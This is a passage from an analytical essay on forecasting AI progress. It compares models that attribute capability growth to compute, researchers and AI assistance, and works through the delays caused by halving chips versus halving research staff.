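Whitfill and colleagues base their projection of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in The Information. They assume that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that a dollar buys more computation every year, as it did between 2018 and 2025. Under these assumptions, compute growth follows its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. In their forecast, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than it would if the trend continued.

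A slowdown delays more distant milestones by more. For example, a horizon might double twice a year until the end of 2027 and once a year afterwards. Starting in January 2026, a milestone four doublings away would arrive on time, one eight doublings away would be two years late, and one 12 doublings away would be four years late. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay, because the 80 percent horizon is shorter and needs more doublings to reach the same milestone.

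The delays also depend on ε staying constant. In the two families of open models behind the estimate, the horizon rose a little less steeply at the largest scales. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute grows, a week-long horizon at 50 percent reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two. This version fits the data slightly better, but the data cover too few models to show which version is right.

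Adding researchers makes less difference. The table shows how much horizon growth slows when compute growth halves but staff numbers keep growing at the same rate.

| Assumption | Fall in horizon growth |
|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone drives algorithms | 50% |
| Researchers get two thirds of the weight; staff grow 1.6-fold a year | about 45% |
| Researchers get two thirds of the weight; staff grow 2.3-fold a year | 38% |
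| Researchers get one third of the weight; staff grow 2.3-fold a year | 44% |

The 45 percent figure is the paper's own. The calculations with 2.3-fold staff growth use Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI, including 3.7-fold annual growth in compute. If a company hired more slowly because the same investors were cutting back on everything, the fall would return to 50 percent.

None of these versions includes AI research labour, so METR's conclusion that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress, without faster growth in training compute, counts against the model's main assumption. It doesn't refute that assumption, because Anthropic's experimental compute could have grown faster than its training compute.

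### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, presents a more detailed model. It divides research into coding labour, experimental compute and research taste, meaning the judgement to choose good experiments and learn from them. Coding labour and experimental compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much each one contributes. AI can supply coding labour and improve research taste. The user sets projections for human staff and chips in advance.

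In the model, adding coders brings diminishing returns because coders working in parallel duplicate each other's work and wait for each other. If useful labour rose with the square root of the number of coders, 100 times as many coders would supply only ten times as much labour. Running more copies of an AI coder would soon add little, especially if the company had no chips left for its experiments. Better research taste avoids both problems because it gets more out of the same experiments.

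The first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. If horizons double every four months, lowering the required horizon from three years of human work to one brings the date forward by about six months. A bigger disagreement is whether each doubling takes less extra effective compute than the one before, which can change the forecast enormously.

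The forecasts moved several times in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had revised its task suite and tested newer models. In August, Lifland and colleagues added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers. The speed-up method extrapolates the speed-up minus one, so a rise from 1.5 times to 2 times counts as a doubling.

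After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which had the most aggressive settings, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent.

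On 10 November, the forecasters all said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update combined several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
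|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend engineers' self-reported speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's newer toy model, if software progress can accelerate without more chips | some time in 2027 |
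| AI Futures Model, matched to the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Lifland and colleagues got the last date by keeping the old model and discarding every simulation that did not match the speed-up. Fewer than 4% of simulations with Kokotajlo's settings reached 1.7. The remaining simulations have unusual combinations of settings, and a simulation can match one observation for the wrong reasons and then get the next year wrong. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates, because it implied slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations. The forecasters also looked for the cause of the original error but came to no strong conclusion.

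Most of the methods draw on METR's report or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the overall speed-up factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If the overall factor was 1.4 and AI supplied 80 percent of the speed-up, AI's own factor was about 1.3.

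Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from judging which figure is best. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even Ajeya Cotra of METR wants far more concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with moving the dates forward but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. That seems a more reasonable response to a single assessment of one company.

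### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and compute. The answer depends on how strongly better models help to produce better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × effort gained per ECI point × ECI points per log unit of efficiency > 1

This calculation uses a return to research of one and 6.5 ECI points per log unit of efficiency. For a 1 percent gain in efficiency to eventually lead to another 1 percent gain, each ECI point must raise research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. At that level, the first gain adds 0.065 ECI points, which raises research effort by 1 percent, and this eventually raises efficiency by another 1 percent.

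Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9 percent a point, compounded, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated. At 9 percent, a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to another 0.59 percent, then 0.34 percent and so on, for a total of about 2.4 percent. The feedback more than doubles the effect of other inputs but can't sustain itself without them.

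The threshold depends on how much past progress came from algorithms. The growth of efficiency appears in the return to research, and multiplying it by 6.5 gives the ECI points that better algorithms add each year, so the condition simplifies to

threshold = yearly growth of research effort ÷ ECI points a year from better algorithms

If effort triples every year, it grows by 1.1 log units a year. The threshold is then about 31 percent if algorithms supply 3.5 of the frontier's 14 points a year, 16 percent if they supply 7, and 10 percent if they supply 10.5. These figures, like the 15 percent, treat log units as percentages. An analyst who attributes most past progress to chips should therefore be more sceptical that AI research can accelerate without more chips.

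Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the effort gained per ECI point from spending. They multiply the share of the research budget spent on running AI assistants by a number for how much more work each chip does as models improve. Older studies imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold of 0.15, AI assistants would have to take up at least half of the research budget if the number is 0.3, and all of it if the number is 0.15. This is a reason to doubt that the threshold is met, but it doesn't rule it out, because no company publishes this share and the studies predate modern coding agents.

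Later evidence suggests the feedback may have become stronger. Anthropic staff's self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model. Taken literally, that increase would exceed the 15 percent threshold if the newer model were less than about 4.5 ECI points ahead. However, Anthropic hasn't published the newer model's score, and the staff polls are weak evidence.

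METR's estimate for the whole company is better evidence, but turning it into a figure for the feedback takes several assumptions. One set of assumptions is that compute and algorithms each supplied half of Anthropic's old pace, that efficiency was tripling every year, and that AI's help built up evenly over the year to October 2026 until it had raised the total pace to 1.7 times its old level. By the end of that year, algorithms would be improving 2.4 times as fast as before, even though the faster progress had used up some of the easier ideas. To produce that speedup in the idea equation, AI must have multiplied research effort about fivefold if λ and β both equal one, or about twelvefold if both equal one half.

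Dividing those increases by the ECI points gained that year puts the feedback at about 55 or 85 percent of the strength needed to pass the threshold, compared with 60 percent for the original 9 percent estimate. METR thinks AI contributed less in late 2025, so the feedback may have been stronger in recent months than this average. It could have passed the threshold by October, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did.

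Passing the threshold might also cause only a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that use compute and are both necessary for training. If they use equal amounts and AI cuts one to almost no compute, overall efficiency roughly doubles, then stops improving until researchers make the other more efficient. Companies might escape such limits by buying more compute with their growing revenue, but the acceleration would then depend on chips again. The condition doesn't give a date either, because it describes whether progress would accelerate at a given moment, not how soon AI would reach a particular level.

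### Extending the trend line

The simplest way to get a date is to extrapolate from past progress without modeling any inputs. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, it reaches a month around May 2028. If it doubles every four months, it reaches a month about a year earlier.

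This method works well while the inputs, including unmeasured ones, keep growing as they did before. For instance, Epoch AI's trend line for the ECI came within a point of GPT-6 Astra's score. The compute-only equations help explain why, since in them steady growth in compute produces steady growth in the horizon, whatever the elasticities are.

Trend extrapolation fails when the rate changes. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast how long it would be by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up. Less than two months later, a new estimate of 12 hours came out, which on a logarithmic scale was more than half of the growth she had expected for the whole year. The estimate is very uncertain, but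 Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

Forecasters can still make this mistake with a detailed model, as the AI Futures Project found in November. But naming the inputs lets them change one and run the model again.

| Method | Fixed in advance | How researchers enter | How compute enters | Main guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Growth in spending | As labour that AI gradually replaces | Through training, research and running AI | Compute needed for full automation |
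| GATE | Technology and the planner's preferences | Through research spending | As an investment the planner chooses | Compute needed for full automation |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute spending | Not at all in the main model | Through training and experiments | That compute alone drives algorithms |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Human staff and chips | Through coding labour and research taste | Through training, experiments and running AI coders | What an Automated Coder requires |
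| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and compute, both held constant | As part of research effort | Through training and research effort | Effort gained per ECI point |
| Trend extrapolation | The rate of progress | Not at all | Not at all | Which past period to extend |

A trend line gives the same date even if a government halves the supply of chips. The forecaster can reduce the slope by hand, but choosing the size of the reduction requires an estimate of how much chips contribute to progress. If OpenAI's trend up to 2025 continues, the horizon reaches one month in 2029. The forecast of 2033 comes entirely from assuming that slower compute growth slows progress.

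Models that name their inputs can also fail to reflect changes in the inputs they leave out. If half of OpenAI's researchers resigned and its compute kept growing as planned, Whitfill and colleagues' main model would still give a date of 2033.

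## Comparing a cut in researchers with a cut in chips

A model that includes researchers, experiments and training compute can be small enough to work through by hand. The example here compares two permanent shocks at the frontier. One halves the number of researchers, and the other halves all the compute used for training and experiments. "Permanent" means that the input stays at half of what it would have been, though it keeps growing at its old rate. Progress eventually returns to its old pace on a lower path, so each shock ends up delaying progress by a fixed number of months.

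### The assumptions

The calculation sets the return to research at 1 and the value of a log unit of effective compute at 6.5 ECI points, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. It gives researchers a third of the weight in research effort and experimental compute two thirds, in line with an estimate the same paper cites for researchers' salaries as a share of the cost of training models. Whitfill and colleagues instead give researchers two thirds, and a variation below uses that weight. The calculation also assumes that the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year.

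These numbers have to be consistent with each other. Gaining 14 points a year at 6.5 points per log unit means effective compute grows by 2.15 log units a year. If research effort triples every year and the return is one, efficiency also triples, which supplies 1.10 of the 2.15. Training compute has to supply the other 1.05, so it has to grow about 2.9-fold a year. That is slower than Epoch AI's long-run trend of 5-fold and a little slower than the 3.3-fold yearly growth in total AI chip capacity that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Progress then comes about equally from compute and algorithms, as Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes at the start. If training compute grows 5-fold a year instead, the return to research would have to be only about a half.

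### The calculation

Start with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one. If half the researchers leave:

research effort = 0.5^(1/3) = 0.794 of its old path

log loss in efficiency = 1 × −ln 0.794 = 0.231

ECI points lost = 6.5 × 0.231 = 1.5

delay = 1.5 ÷ 14 × 12 = 1.3 months

If half the chips disappear, the loss has two parts:

research effort = 0.5^(2/3) = 0.630 of its old path

log loss in efficiency = 1 × −ln 0.630 = 0.462

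log loss in training compute = −ln 0.5 = 0.693

ECI points lost = 6.5 × (0.462 + 0.693) = 7.5

delay = 7.5 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.4 months

For other values of σ, only research effort changes. When σ is 2.58, the estimate for raw compute by Whitfill and Wu, ρ is 1.58 ÷ 2.58 = 0.612, and 0.5^0.612 is 0.654. The combining formula then gives

researchers halved: (⅓ × 0.654 + ⅔)^(1/0.612) = 0.819

chips halved: (⅓ + ⅔ × 0.654)^(1/0.612) = 0.652

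When σ is zero, effort equals the scarcer input, so it halves in both cases.

| σ | Effort, researchers halved | Effort, chips halved | Delay, researchers halved | Delay, chips halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 82% | 65% | 1.1 months | 6.2 months |
| 1 | 79% | 63% | 1.3 months | 6.4 months |
| 0.2 | 64% | 55% | 2.5 months | 7.2 months |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 3.9 months | 7.7 months |

Chips matter more here because they enter the model twice. Smaller training runs add 3.9 months of delay in every row, however easily researchers and experiments replace each other. Fewer experiments add another 2.4 to 3.9 months. Researchers affect capability only through better algorithms, so the delay from losing them depends much more on σ.

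Halving chips also slows progress more than halving researchers when capability is measured by time horizon. With the elasticity of 0.454 from Whitfill and colleagues, halving chips eventually makes the time horizon 41 percent shorter than it would have been, and halving researchers makes it 10 percent shorter. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the delays are 5.3 months and 1.1 months. If it doubles every four months, they are 3.0 and 0.6 months. The ratio between the delays stays at about five to one because both cuts lower capability by reducing effective compute.

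### How the delay builds up

The two delays also arrive at different speeds. Smaller training runs affect the next models that companies train, while a loss of research effort reduces efficiency only gradually. If λ and β both equal one and efficiency had been tripling every year, then after t years

efficiency relative to its old path = f + (1 − f) ÷ 3^t

where f is research effort relative to its old path. With σ at one, the delays are as follows.

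| Time since the cut | Researchers halved | Chips halved |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 months | 3.9 months |
| One year | 0.8 months | 5.4 months |
| Two years | 1.1 months | 6.1 months |
| Long run | 1.3 months | 6.4 months |

An analyst who compared the two cuts after only a few months would therefore overestimate the difference between the two inputs. In practice, delays would start somewhat later for both, because companies would still have nearly finished models to release.

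Halving an input's *growth* eventually causes a much longer delay than halving its amount. At the growth rates assumed here, halving the growth of all compute would eventually add about five months of delay every year, while halving the growth of research staff would add about one month every year. Some forecasts may seem to disagree because one author cut the amount of an input and another cut its growth.

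### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table keeps σ at one and changes a single assumption in each row.

| Change | Researchers halved | Chips halved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 months | 6.4 months |
| Researchers get two thirds of the weight | 2.6 months | 5.1 months |
| Return to research is one half | 0.6 months | 5.1 months |
| Return to research is two | 2.6 months | 9.0 months |
| Frontier gains 28 points a year | 0.6 months | 3.2 months |
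| AI supplies half of research labour | 0.5 months | 7.0 months |
| The more productive half of researchers leaves | 2.4 months | 6.4 months |

Putting more weight on researchers narrows the gap between the two delays. It lengthens the delay from a cut in researchers and, because experiments then matter less, shortens the delay from a cut in chips. A higher return to research lengthens both delays. It adds more months to the chip delay, but the ratio of the chip delay to the researcher delay falls from five to 3.5.

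The faster baseline takes the doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic and applies it to the whole frontier. Each shock still lowers the frontier by the same number of ECI points, but the frontier makes them up in half the time. A shorter delay therefore doesn't mean the input has become less important.

The row on AI labour assumes that AI systems do as much research work as people and can work without them. Losing half the researchers then reduces total labour by only a quarter. Losing half the chips also reduces labour by a quarter, because half the AI systems stop running, and it halves experiments and training compute as well.

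AI may be less independent of researchers than this. According to thezvi, staff told METR that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from AI assisting people rather than from fully autonomous work. Kwa (2026) similarly treats AI as multiplying each researcher's output. He starts from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If AI only multiplies what people do, losing half the researchers halves the labour, and the delay is again 1.3 months.

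The company might try to replace the missing people by running more AI. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt this would work well. On the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than the gains from human work.

Weaker models also give researchers less help, which slows the next round of research. At the feedback strength Cunningham and colleagues estimate, this would eventually multiply both delays by about 2.4, to 3.1 months for the cut in researchers and 15.5 months for the cut in chips. The ranking stays the same because the feedback depends on how much capability falls, whatever the cause.

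In the last row, ten of every 100 researchers do half the work and the other 90 contribute equally. The more productive half then does 72 percent of the work, and losing it has nearly twice the effect of losing an average half. For this loss to have a larger effect than halving the chips, the researchers who left would need to have done about 97 percent of the work.

### What could reverse the ranking

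None of the changes in the table reverses the ranking alone. With σ at one, researchers matter more only if

w × r > 1 + (1 − w) × r

where w is their weight and r is the return to research. The left side is the loss from halving researchers, and the right side is the loss from halving chips through training and experiments, both in multiples of ln 2. If r is one, no weight below 100 percent is enough. If r is two, the weight has to exceed 75 percent.

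The ranking therefore reverses only if two assumptions change at once. With Douglas and Verstyuk's weight of 80 percent on researchers and a return of two, halving researchers loses 6.2 months and halving chips loses 5.4. That weight probably overstates the role of staff at a frontier company. In a more plausible combination, researchers get two thirds of the weight and the most productive people leave, and the ranking reverses if the departing half had done more than three quarters of the work.

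The frontier-experiments version of Whitfill and Wu's model poses a stronger challenge. If a company halves its research compute and the size of its training runs, each frontier-scale experiment needs half as much compute, so the company can run as many as before. Research effort doesn't fall, and the chip shock sets the company back only the 3.9 months from smaller training runs. The estimate of σ in this version is about zero, so halving researchers halves research effort and also sets the company back 3.9 months.

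The table's figure of 7.7 months for a σ of zero therefore combines two assumptions from different estimates. It treats raw compute as the input to research, but the evidence for a σ near zero comes from the version that counts frontier experiments. In that version, cutting researchers slows progress more than cutting chips if the return is above one. The return might well be higher there, because the number of frontier experiments has grown much more slowly than raw compute. But the estimate relies on very weak data, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, so it lowers confidence in the ranking but isn't a strong enough reason to reverse it.

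The company's response could matter almost as much. Suppose it starts with OpenAI's 2024 split and, as in the earlier example, protects its final training runs by cutting experiments from 90 units to 40. In the original model with σ at one, this reduces the delay from the chip cut from 6.4 months to 3.0. The cut in researchers would then cause the longer delay if researchers' weight exceeded 54 percent.

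That result is suspicious, however. With the elasticities assumed here, a company would do best to use 60 percent of its research compute on final runs, which implies that OpenAI's actual budget is a huge mistake. More likely, the model undervalues experiments, and cutting them so deeply would set progress back by more than 3.0 months.

Researchers might also adapt their algorithms to a compute shortage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. A lasting shortage could lead them to look for methods that suit smaller training runs, which would shorten the chip delay. At first, though, the shortage would make existing methods less useful, so the delay could be longer than the model predicts.

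### From a policy to an input

A visa rule or a chip ban is unlikely to halve the number of researchers or chips at the frontier. In the original model, losing 1 percent of researchers delays progress by about half a day, and losing 1 percent of chips delays it by about three days. Losing 10 percent of chips causes the same delay as losing 41 percent of researchers.

The first step in evaluating a policy is to estimate how much of an input companies would lose after replacing what they can. In the earlier visa example, the company ended the year with 1,390 researchers instead of 1,400, which would delay it by less than half a day even if the loss were permanent. If a chip rule blocked half of a leading company's supply, and the company replaced three fifths of the missing chips by renting or buying elsewhere, its compute would fall by 20 percent and the delay would be about two months. These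 figures would be a poor guide to Chinese companies, which can copy from the leader.

A restriction can also move an input elsewhere. If a chipmaker can't export some of its chips and sells them to the leading company instead, raising that company's compute by 5 percent, the frontier moves forward by about two weeks. If a researcher can't get a visa but joins the same employer's foreign office, the employer may lose almost nothing. A policy can therefore reduce one country's supply of chips or researchers while having little effect on the frontier, or even speeding it up.

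### Judging someone else's attribution

Readers can check a published claim about compute, researchers or AI assistance in five steps.

1. Find the exact outcome. "AI accounts for 80 percent" could refer to all progress, to a recent speed-up or to the gap between two companies. The METR figure refers to a speed-up at one company on well-specified tasks. A claim that doesn't name the outcome, the period and the developers it covers is too vague to test.

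2. See whether the analyst measured each input separately. Multiplying training compute by a constant doesn't measure experimental compute, and total staff is a poor substitute for researchers. METR saw separate records for many inputs at Anthropic, and it published a table of the important evidence that the redactions did and did not let it discuss, so readers can see where they have to rely on its judgement.

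3. Vary how easily one input replaces another. Small differences in σ matter little for a halving but can matter enormously for a large increase. With the mild complementarity considered in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, halving researchers costs 1.3 months, the same as with a σ of one. Yet unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, whereas with a σ of one there would be no limit.

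4. Test the model on years that the analyst didn't use to fit it. Forecasts published in advance are good for this. For example, thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate of about two. However, a successful forecast supports an attribution only if the inputs grew at different rates in the test period. If compute grows 4-fold and staff 1.5-fold, for example, a model that gives researchers one third of the weight predicts that effort will grow 2.9-fold, and one that gives them two thirds predicts 2.1-fold. Even that difference would eventually be worth only about two ECI points, less than the margin of error on a single frontier model.

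5. Look for a range that covers the analyst's choices as well as statistical noise. METR's confidence interval for the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, is narrower than the range that Lorica reports across different ways of analysing the benchmarks. For the comparison worked through here, the separate changes to the original model give roughly 0.5 to 4 months for halving researchers and 3 to 9 months for halving chips. Those ranges overlap, but the shared assumptions have to match before anyone compares them. A faster baseline, for example, shortens both delays, so pairing the longest researcher delay with the shortest chip delay would mix incompatible cases.
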